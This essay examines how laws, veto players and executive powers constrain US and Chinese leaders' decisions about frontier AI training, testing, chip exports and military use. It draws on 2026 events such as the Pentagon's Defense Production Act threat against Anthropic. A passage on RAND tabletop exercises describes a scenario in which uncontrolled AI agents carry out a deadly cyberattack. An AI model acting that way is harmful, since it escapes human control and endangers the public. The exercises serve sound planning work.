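# Institutional constraints on national leaders' decisions about advanced AI development

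## The decisions at stake and what counts as a constraint

Governments in the United States and China can speed up, slow down or redirect the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Much of that power belongs to the US president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party. Institutional constraints are the laws, bodies and expected repercussions that limit what these two leaders can order. Political scientists have long studied such limits in budgets, trade and war. Applying the same ideas to AI is newer, and much of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

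A head of government may have to decide whether to halt the training of an AI model at a domestic company. Advisers warn that the model may turn out to be dangerous, perhaps good enough at breaking into computer systems to disable a power grid. They can't be sure, because the training isn't finished. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. The advisers also report that a rival state is months behind, so a six-month halt might use up the whole lead. But if training continues and the warning was right, the harm may well start in the leader's own country.

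Donald Trump faced a milder version of this in May 2026. The White House had drafted an executive order (a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, which must rest on the Constitution or a statute) inviting AI companies to give the government early access to new models. Company executives were due at the signing on May 21. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called it off, telling journalists "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a revised text without a ceremony. He didn't need anyone else's agreement to cancel the first version or sign the second.

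### Six choices that can reach a leader

A head of government may have to make at least six choices of this kind: whether to halt or permit a training run, whether to require tests before a release, whether to allow exports of advanced chips, whether to take over a company's models, whether to approve a military use, and whether to make a deal with the rival.

Belfield sketches a possible permanent system for controlling training. A company would notify the government before a frontier run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it would need a regulator's approval, as a rocket company does before a launch. Runs that broke the rules would have to stop. The proposal is easier to picture than most regulation because it involves so few firms. Belfield estimates five to ten of the largest companies in the world, each doing a frontier run at most once or twice a year.

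Washington has been most active on testing before release, but the result is hard to classify. The order Trump signed in June keeps a voluntary early-access window for models with advanced hacking ability and expressly rules out treating that window as a licence, according to The Washington Times (2026). Yet later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. That arrangement looks much like a licence, though no rule requires it. A company's freedom to refuse such a request presumably depends on what else the government could do to it. In September the White House added another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles,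 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Chip exports matter because frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised processors, and the best come from the American company Nvidia. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just moved to tighten access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A leader's decision to permit sales can therefore have little effect.

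A government could take over a company's models by seizing them outright. Belfield describes a consensual version, in which the United States, its allies and the companies would form a partnership to move frontier training into heavily secured facilities and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

Leaders have recently made decisions about military use through deals with the rival. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike (Werbach 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). Two years later Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement, but its scope is unclear from Bessent's account. In a single interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with the technology and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A system that picked targets in a small skirmish without human involvement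 would violate the first version but not the second. A summit in September had already produced a channel for handling AI incidents, though no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Unlike the other five choices, a deal requires a foreign government's consent.

These choices affect one another. Every advanced chip that reaches the rival shortens the lead, and a shorter lead makes a halt riskier. Werbach argues that the Biden administration saw AI as a race the United States could lead but not necessarily win, so it tried to delay Chinese frontier development while promoting safety rules at home. In his account, the Trump administration, working under the same Constitution, thinks the race can be won outright, so it finds safety rules less pressing and sales of American technology more attractive.

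### The two governments in outline

The US Constitution divides power among three branches. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes laws and approves federal spending. The president carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and directs departments such as Commerce, which licenses chip exports. Federal courts rule on whether laws and orders are valid, but only when somebody with a right to sue brings a case. A bill needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, though two thirds of each house can override a veto. Presidents can act alone where the Constitution or a statute gives them authority, and over the decades Congress has given them a lot of authority over trade, emergencies and defence production. The fifty states have their own legislatures and courts. Voters elect a president every four years and the whole House every two.

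In China the Communist Party leads the state, a principle written into the first article of the constitution in 2018. The state has a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet under a premier (the State Council), ministries and courts, but the party chooses the people who run them and has committees inside them. In practice the legislature approves what the party leadership sends it, and no court can strike down that leadership's decisions. The Politburo Standing Committee, a small group of senior officials headed by the general secretary, is at the top of the party, and party bodies called central commissions set policy across ministries. Xi has been general secretary since 2012. He is also state president, a less powerful office, and chairs the Central Military Commission, through which the party controls the armed forces.

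### Constraint, discretion and veto player

A constraint is a rule, body or expected consequence that makes some choice impossible, slower or more damaging for a leader. Discretion is the range of choices a leader can make without anyone else's consent. A leader can have complete discretion over a decision and still face a constraint. For example, no one could have stopped Trump from signing the May draft, but he might have expected it to hurt him later.

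Constraints differ in when they take effect. Some require prior consent. A US president, for example, cannot ratify a treaty until two thirds of the senators present have approved it. Others let a court, a legislature or the next leader reverse a decision later. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that frontier AI regulation was "now government policy" in the United States, in large part because of an executive order Biden had signed the year before. Trump revoked that order four months later, on his first day back in office. A third kind consists of political consequences, such as lost votes, angry allies or a revolt in the leader's own party. These constrain a leader only if the leader expects them and cares about them.

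The difference between prior consent and later reversal is large for AI. A court can void an export licence, but it can't bring back chips that have already shipped. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), people will copy them within hours, and no later ruling will undo that. A decision to halt a training run is easier to reverse, though the lost months can't be recovered.

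The standard term for someone whose prior consent is necessary is "veto player", which comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines veto players as individual or collective actors whose agreement is required to change the status quo. In the United States, the Constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players for legislation. Elsewhere, the parties in a coalition can be veto players. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) develops this concept into a theory of when policy can change. Its central idea is the "winset" of the status quo, the set of outcomes that every veto player would accept in place of the present policy.

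In a hypothetical example, testing rules are scored from 0 (none) to 10 (a licence for every model), and current policy is at 1. The House would like 3, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and each will accept anything closer to its own favourite than the current 1. The House then accepts anything between 1 and 5, the Senate anything between 1 and 7, and the president anything above 1. All three accept only policies between 1 and 5, so the president can't get 8. The outcome within that range depends heavily on who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The House would propose 3, while the president would propose something just short of 5. If the House's favourite were 1, policy couldn't change. In general, the room for change shrinks as veto players become more numerous, further apart and more united internally.

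Tsebelis puts the United States among the countries with many veto players, where one should expect policy to be stable, but American AI policy has not been stable. Neither Biden's order nor his Diffusion Rule, which controlled chip exports, lasted, and the 2026 testing order was signed less than two weeks after the ceremony for it was cancelled. I don't think this refutes the theory, which is about legislation.

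Executive orders and agency rules need only the president's agreement, so the same country can have three veto players for one AI decision but only one for another.

Veto players are harder to count in China. Tsebelis counts the party as the only veto player in a dominant-party system, but he was writing mainly about democracies. It is unclear who inside the Chinese Communist Party has to agree to a decision.

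### Four questions to ask of any constraint

A constraint that looks strong on paper may do very little. Its effect depends partly on who can invoke it, how fast it works, whether it can compel action or only block it, and whether the leader can remove it.

Whether a constraint is used depends partly on the motives of those who can invoke it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) states the approach's basic assumption that people with a veto will use it to further their own interests. A veto therefore does not necessarily make AI development safer. A senator whose state has many data centres, for example, might block a halt to training for reasons unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

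The length of a training run is one measure of whether a constraint acts fast enough. The most capable systems take months to train, by Belfield's account, so a lawsuit or a bill that takes a year will finish after the training does. Governments can be slow even when the leader has already decided. Trump signed the testing order in early June and the White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but it still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

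A leader can usually remove or redirect a constraint that the executive branch has set up for itself. The Commerce Department has an AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is supposed to be independent. PBS News reported in November 2026 that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). The request may be innocent, since a president who takes AI risk seriously would want test results quickly. Still, staff who answer to the White House will find it harder to deliver a result it doesn't want. A president could not gain control of the Senate's vote on treaties with an informal request.

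### Why a veto cannot make a passive leader act

A veto protects the status quo, whatever it is. Tsebelis argues that multiple veto players keep budget deficits stable. Deficits stay high where they were already high, as in Italy, and low where they were already low, as in Switzerland. He was replying to some economists who had argued that multiple veto players cause deficits.

The status quo in American frontier AI is that companies train models without asking for federal permission. If the leader in the opening example hears the warning and does nothing, there is no order for a court to strike down and no bill for the Senate to reject. Adding ten more bodies with a veto would change nothing, and the training run would finish on schedule. But if the leader tried to halt the run through new legislation, any one of those ten bodies could block it.

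The default differs between decisions, though. Advanced chips need a licence for export to China, so they stay at home if a president does nothing, and a veto over new licences would favour caution. Release rules also differ between the two countries. Werbach notes that China has licensing assessments for chatbots, under its internet regulator, and a compulsory registry of algorithms. Officials in Beijing can therefore hold up a public chatbot by not approving it, whereas in the US it can be released without any official acting.

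Congress can in principle force a reluctant leader to act by writing a duty into law, and with two thirds of each house it can do so over a veto. A court can sometimes order officials to carry out a duty that a statute already imposes. Both routes still rely on the executive branch to do the work, such as inspecting a data centre or testing a model.

Tsebelis doesn't say whether this is a flaw, because people who dislike current policy will want a system that can change it quickly and people who like it will want one that can't. On AI, the same person may want both. Someone who fears an uncontrolled training run wants a president who can stop it within days, but may be just as afraid of a president who can seize the model that quickly. Extra vetoes make it harder to seize the model but also harder to stop the run, and whether they help overall depends heavily on how good the leader's judgement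 is.

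## How much a leader's own judgement matters

Another president might have changed course on the 2026 testing order as Trump did, even though the decision looks like one man's judgement. Anyone in the office would have faced the same companies, the same competition from China and the same uncertainty about what the models could do. If most leaders would make similar choices in the same circumstances, it matters little who is in charge, and there is less to gain from guarding against a bad leader.

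It is hard to measure how much a leader's own judgement matters, because countries don't pick leaders at random. Voters who fear a rival may elect a candidate who promises to race. If AI development then speeds up, the fear may have caused both the election result and the faster development. Economists who study growth have the same problem. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, cite evidence that American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom and that coups are rarer in fast-growing countries. Simply comparing growth under different leaders therefore doesn't isolate the leaders' effect, because growth also influences who stays in power.

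### What happens when a leader dies in office

Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the state of the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, since a bad economy might motivate an assassin. They had usable growth data for 57 of the other 77 deaths.

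For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death. They wanted to know whether growth changed, in either direction, by more than it usually does in the same country. Both good and bad leaders die, and the average change was almost exactly zero. If leaders don't matter, the changes around deaths should be about as large as the changes at any other time, but their variance was 31% higher.

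Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Over five-year periods, the extra variance implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds √(0.312 × 6² / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years, this would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. The calculation assumes that a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

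Their checks support a causal reading. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect vanished, and past growth didn't predict when leaders would die. The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time on one of their two main tests and about 2% of the time on the other.

The effect came mainly from autocracies. Across 29 deaths of autocrats, the same calculation gives 2.1 points of growth a year, while 22 deaths of leaders in democracies produced no detectable change. Growth also shifted sharply after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but not after those of fifteen who ruled with them. These samples are tiny, and the result for democracies has another possible explanation. The method can't detect an effect if successive leaders are alike. If a prime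 minister dies and a colleague with the same programme takes over, growth may not change even if prime ministers matter a great deal.

We can be fairly confident that autocrats affect economic growth without knowing whether a particular autocrat has helped or harmed it. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Growth is so noisy that even a long rule leaves too little data to separate skill from luck.

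### Who seeks nuclear weapons and who starts wars

China fits poorly with the finding about parties. The Communist Party has ruled it since 1949, yet one of the most dramatic changes in Jones and Olken's data followed Mao Zedong's death in 1976. Growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. A single case could be a coincidence, as Jones and Olken say, but this one suggests that a party can exist without being able to restrain its leader.

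Earlier researchers had compared democracies with autocracies and found little difference in how often they sought nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) separated out personalist rule, in which one leader controls appointments and policy and no party or military body can reliably check them. They argue that personalist leaders have more reason to want nuclear weapons and fewer people who can stop them. A dictator who fears a coup has good reason to keep the army weak, which leaves the regime exposed to foreign attack. Nuclear weapons deter attackers without strengthening the generals, because scientists build them and scientists rarely lead coups. Such a leader can also keep paying for a nuclear programme while the population goes hungry, as North Korea's did in the 1990s.

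The draft version, Way and Weeks (2012), covers the years 1946 to 2009. Way and Weeks classified regimes using eight questions, such as whether high office depends on the leader's personal favour and whether the politburo is a rubber stamp. By this measure Mao was a personalist ruler and Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, wasn't. According to one list of nuclear programmes, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years in power, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. According to a second list, the figures were 7% and 2.1%.

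That gap could exist simply because personalist regimes are bad at building bombs and spend decades trying. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and never got one. Way and Weeks therefore also ran a test that counted only the start of each programme, and found that a personalist regime was 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as another regime to begin one in any given year. This is a better test, but it relies on 15 or 17 starts, and in some versions the result is only weakly significant. Their main result held when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

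A country doesn't need personalist rule to build a nuclear weapon. The United States built the first one, and Britain, France and India later built their own. Personalist rule may even make success less likely. In an article excerpted in CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them.

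*What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) argues that a leader's military, family and working life before taking office shapes how much risk that leader will accept. Much of the evidence concerns military service. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) used data on more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. It found that those most likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes had either served in the military without seeing combat or had been rebels. Horowitz and Stam think service makes people comfortable with using force, while combat teaches them its dangers. Rebels have already taken a great risk with their own lives. In a 2015 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk about their own related study, researchers reported that former rebels were five times more likely to pursue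 nuclear weapons than similar leaders who had never rebelled.

Countries in dangerous regions may choose soldiers as leaders and also fight more wars, which could explain the substantial link Horowitz and Stam found between leaders' military backgrounds and war. In a draft of their study, Horowitz and Stam (2012) tried to deal with this by adjusting for how likely each leader was to have a military background, and by looking separately at leaders who took office by the most nearly random route. Neither approach is as convincing as studying what happens after a leader dies of something like a heart attack, as Jones and Olken did. They found no unusual change in armed conflict after such deaths, but they studied far fewer leaders than Horowitz and Stam, and they warn that wars are rare enough for their sample to have missed a real effect.

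### How far these results carry over to AI

Economic growth depends on harvests, export prices and millions of private decisions, so a leader who can shift it can presumably shift a single policy more easily. But Jones and Olken's results varied by policy. Inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, while the evidence on government spending was mixed and they found no clear effect on trade. Trade is the closest of these to chip exports, but they had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths, so their result is weak evidence that leaders don't affect trade.

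It matters who is president of the United States, even though the growth results might suggest that it hardly does. Labelling the whole country a democracy hides the fact that, on a decision that needs nobody else's consent, like the testing order, a president's position is closer to an autocrat's, at least until a court, Congress or a successor intervenes.

For China, much depends on whether Xi more closely resembles Mao or Jiang in Way and Weeks's sense. Even if he resembles Mao, the research doesn't show what he would decide about AI. The growth studies found that results vary more under leaders with few constraints, but did not find that they are worse on average. Jones and Olken note that democratic institutions might have blocked Samora Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but also Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. An unchecked leader who takes AI risk seriously could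 stop a training run that a more constrained government would debate for months.

The nuclear results apply less well to AI. A government has to start a nuclear weapons programme, pay for it over many years and often put up with sanctions. American companies started training frontier AI without any decision by a president, and they earn money from it. Governments also don't sanction each other merely for training chatbots. A personalist leader's unusual ability to bear costs and isolation is therefore less relevant to ordinary AI development. It would matter more for a secret state project, or for breaking an international agreement by continuing development after other countries had stopped.

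### Officials in simulated AI crises

None of these studies observed anyone making a decision about AI. The closest substitute is a tabletop exercise, in which people play officials in an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of these exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

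*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which 50 players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players who suspected China wanted an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action near Taiwan. Players who suspected an AI system outside anyone's control wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly do both. In the second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. Those who had recommended confronting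 China would have alienated the government whose help they now needed most.

Players in another scenario split over values as well as facts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China launched a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. A leader who expects such an advantage has a reason to see every required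 consent as a dangerous delay.

Prior beliefs mattered in the same way when the threat was biological. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants across ten exercises responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Their recommendations depended on their answers to questions such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely increased it, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them.

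*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The players also spent time arguing about whether they were in a crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one.

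All of this is weak evidence about what a real leader would do. A RAND session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, and the players don't risk losing an election or a war. In the American exercises, no one played the president, and the players only recommended a course of action. RAND also chose the scenarios and the players, partly by looking for officials with an interest in AI, who may take a warning about a model more seriously than a busy head of government would. The published reports describe the discussions but mostly don't say how many players favoured each option. The exercises were meant to find gaps in planning, which they seem to do well. Their most useful result for predicting leaders' decisions is that informed people who saw the same briefing recommended opposite courses of action.

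### How many people have to agree

When advisers disagree like this, the outcome depends on how many of them have to say yes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with what they called a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve it. Everyone in the model sometimes accepts bad projects and sometimes rejects good ones. A hierarchy lets through fewer projects, both good and bad.

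Suppose three people each approve a harmful act with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.8, and that their judgements are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all three have to agree, a harmful act goes ahead with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and a good one with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If any one of them can approve it, an act is blocked only when all three reject it, so a harmful act goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 and a good one with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

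| Approval needed from | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| All three | 0.027 | 0.512 |
| Any two of three | 0.216 | 0.896 |
| Any one of three | 0.657 | 0.992 |

Requiring all three people to approve blocks more than nine tenths of the harmful acts that one person would have let through, but it also blocks almost half of the good acts. A majority vote lets through fewer harmful acts and blocks fewer good ones than a single decision-maker does, which is the usual argument for committees. But no rule requires a US president to follow a majority of the cabinet.

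Whether three consents are better than one depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much damage they do. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, requiring all three consents is worthwhile once the damage from a harmful one is about 1.05 times the benefit of a good one. If only one proposal in a hundred is harmful, the damage has to be more than 104 times the benefit. People who want AI decisions tightly constrained often think the worst outcomes would do thousands of times more harm than any single project would do good. People who want leaders free to act tend to doubt that, so the two groups could accept every number in the table and still want different rules.

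### Launching and halting a project

Suppose three officials must all approve a frontier training run before it can launch. With the same probabilities, only 2.7% of harmful runs go ahead, but 48.8% of good ones are blocked. A government that cares mostly about avoiding disaster might accept that.

Now suppose the three officials are deciding whether to halt a run that has already begun. If all three have to agree, they stop only 51.2% of dangerous runs. The same officials, under the same rule, kept out almost every harmful launch, but here they let nearly half of dangerous runs continue. If any one of them can order a halt, they stop 99.2% of dangerous runs, but also 65.7% of safe ones. Ten officials who could each order a halt would stop 97% of safe runs, so hardly any project would finish.

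A government could require three consents to launch a run and let one named official pause it. That official would miss 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly pause 30% of safe ones. The wrongful pauses would be a real disadvantage in a close race, but they would be much less frequent than the 65.7% expected if any of three officials could pause a run. If restarting a paused run required all three consents, a mistaken pause could last a long time. No arrangement removes both kinds of error, and better judgement would help under any of them.

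The calculation for three people assumes three separate judgements. If two advisers always copy the leader, a harmful act goes ahead with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.8, exactly as if the leader had decided alone. If each adviser copies the leader only half the time and otherwise thinks independently, a harmful act still passes with probability 0.3 × 0.65² = 0.127, more than four times the figure for three independent people. Copying can come from cowardice, but an adviser may also check a proposal less carefully because they know two other people will check it.

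People who rely on the same information can also reach the same judgement without meaning to. In the European exercises, the governments had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT and depended on what its developer told them. If three ministers read the same company report and the report is wrong, their three approvals are worth little more than one.

Personalist rulers deliberately produce this kind of agreement. Way and Weeks describe how these rulers fill important posts with relatives, trusted cronies or people too obscure to be a threat. An organisation chart of such a government may show a dozen people who have to approve a decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether those people judged it independently until one of them refuses to sign.

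## What a US president can order without Congress

Congress has already given US presidents several powers that reach AI companies, although most of them long predate frontier AI. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, looks for ways to track and license AI chips, training and releases without new legislation. It deliberately includes long shots, and still concludes that existing powers couldn't support a full licensing system. But a president can do quite a lot with these powers, some of it within a day.

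### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production and gather industrial information for national defence. Its strongest powers are in section 101, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code. To use them, the president need only deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", without declaring an emergency. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence, and under official guidance these powers now cover cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics.

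A priority order puts the government's contract ahead of a company's other contracts. The government can also require any company capable of the work to accept the contract. Agencies routinely use these orders for defence purchases, including software. An AI company under a priority order would have to serve the military's requests before anyone else's. Employment contracts are exempt, so a president couldn't use these orders to draft a company's researchers.

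The allocation power goes further, letting the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for defence. The government used it during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories, but has seldom used it since. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the former military appeals judge James Baker, who thinks the wording is the kind that government lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching".

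Section 101 has one real limit. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without badly disrupting civilian supply. Trump made that finding for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020. A president could plausibly make it for advanced AI chips too.

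Section 705 of the DPA also lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries. When LawAI wrote, the department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

### Biden's reporting rule

Biden's October 2023 order appears to have used section 705 more ambitiously. It told Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. The companies had to describe their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the rule applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. By the end of January 2024, Commerce was demanding reports.

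Critics objected that the Defense Production Act was for increasing production, not restricting it, and that AI wasn't an emergency. LawAI found both arguments legally dubious. It was more concerned that companies had to keep reporting indefinitely, because earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time. No company had sued when LawAI's memo came out.

When Trump revoked the order, he removed the basis for the reports without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. Section 705 was unaffected, so a later president could reissue the order, and the president after that could cancel it. A company planning its safety testing for the next ten years can't rely much on such a rule.

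### Foreign transactions and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit economic transactions that involve a foreign country or citizen. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Biden's order used IEEPA to start work on a rule that would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who rented enough computing power to train a dangerous model.

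IEEPA has two large gaps for AI. It does not cover transactions with no foreign party, and Congress exempted "information" and "informational materials". It is unclear whether a judge would count model weights as information. Judges may also be wary of reading the law broadly, since the Supreme Court has struck down most of the tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers.

Export controls don't require an emergency. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations, and it can act quickly. On August 26, 2022, it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately. Nvidia later altered its chips to stay under the limits, and in October 2023 Commerce also restricted the altered versions, without the usual 30-day wait.

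The Commerce Department could control models in a similar way. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a company might need licences for some of its own staff to work with its model weights. But published software is generally exempt. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption code, ruling that they restrained speech in advance. The government would have a better argument for restricting weights, because people can't read them. Even so, *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of models that anyone can download.

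### Contracts and secrets

The Procurement Act also lets a president set terms for federal contracts, as long as the terms have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. Courts apply this test leniently, and LawAI thinks an order putting safety conditions into every federal AI contract would probably survive a lawsuit. A company can avoid such conditions by not selling to the government, unless the government also bars its contractors from dealing with companies that refuse the conditions.

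Two statutes let agencies exclude a supplier from contracts. 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the defence secretary keep a company out of contracts for national security systems because of the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert those systems. The secretary must first decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. 41 U.S.C. 4713 gives agency heads across the government a similar power. It covers sabotage by anyone, not only an adversary, but the agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to reply. Neither statute lets the government stop a company from training models or selling them to private customers.

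Classification is an even weaker tool. Presidents decide by executive order what counts as secret, but the current rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They would apply to a model built in a government project, but not to one that a company built with its own money. Congress allowed the government to keep nuclear weapons designs secret even when a private person creates them, but it has passed no comparable law for AI.

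### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company didn't agree to that term by that Friday.

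Rozenshtein explains that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If he wanted Claude without the contractual limits, government lawyers could say he was asking for an existing product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service, and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anybody. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had studied the DPA's application to AI, thought neither argument was certain to succeed. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions, somewhat favors the government.

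The government's position was weaker if Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they don't normally produce, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly and didn't. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government can point to the DPA's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. But forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training choices count as expression, which courts haven't settled.

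The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on an old statute that only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies. The government would therefore have started from a better position against Anthropic than against Apple.

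By Friday, before any judge had to rule on the Defense Production Act (DPA) threat, the administration had apparently dropped it and turned to a supply chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain federal purchases and contracts, as Lawfare reported. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because a DPA order implies that the military badly needs Claude, while the designation implies that Claude is too risky to buy.

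A president's threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. Refusing a Defense Production Act order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest while asking a judge for an emergency order blocking it. Many executives would rather negotiate. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes even the administration's voluntary testing framework as a de facto licensing system.

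### "Stop this training run"

Suppose a president wants to halt a training run that an American company is conducting in its own data centre, with American staff and private money. No statute expressly gives the president that power. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president could restrict the company's dealings with foreign customers or investors, but the run would continue. Export controls could keep the finished model from going abroad. Losing federal contracts would hurt the company, but it might decide that the model was worth more.

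The DPA offers two workarounds, both of which LawAI describes as unprecedentedly aggressive. The government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order a company to do other work before training the model. For example, the Pentagon might place a priority order large enough to fill the data centre for six months. It would have to pay for the computing and argue that national defence required it, and a judge might well see that the real purpose was to stop the training run. Allocation wouldn't require a purchase, and the scarcity test might not protect the company, since Congress applied it to the general distribution of a "material" and a data centre is a facility. But even during the pandemic, agencies used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made, not to stop a company from making something.

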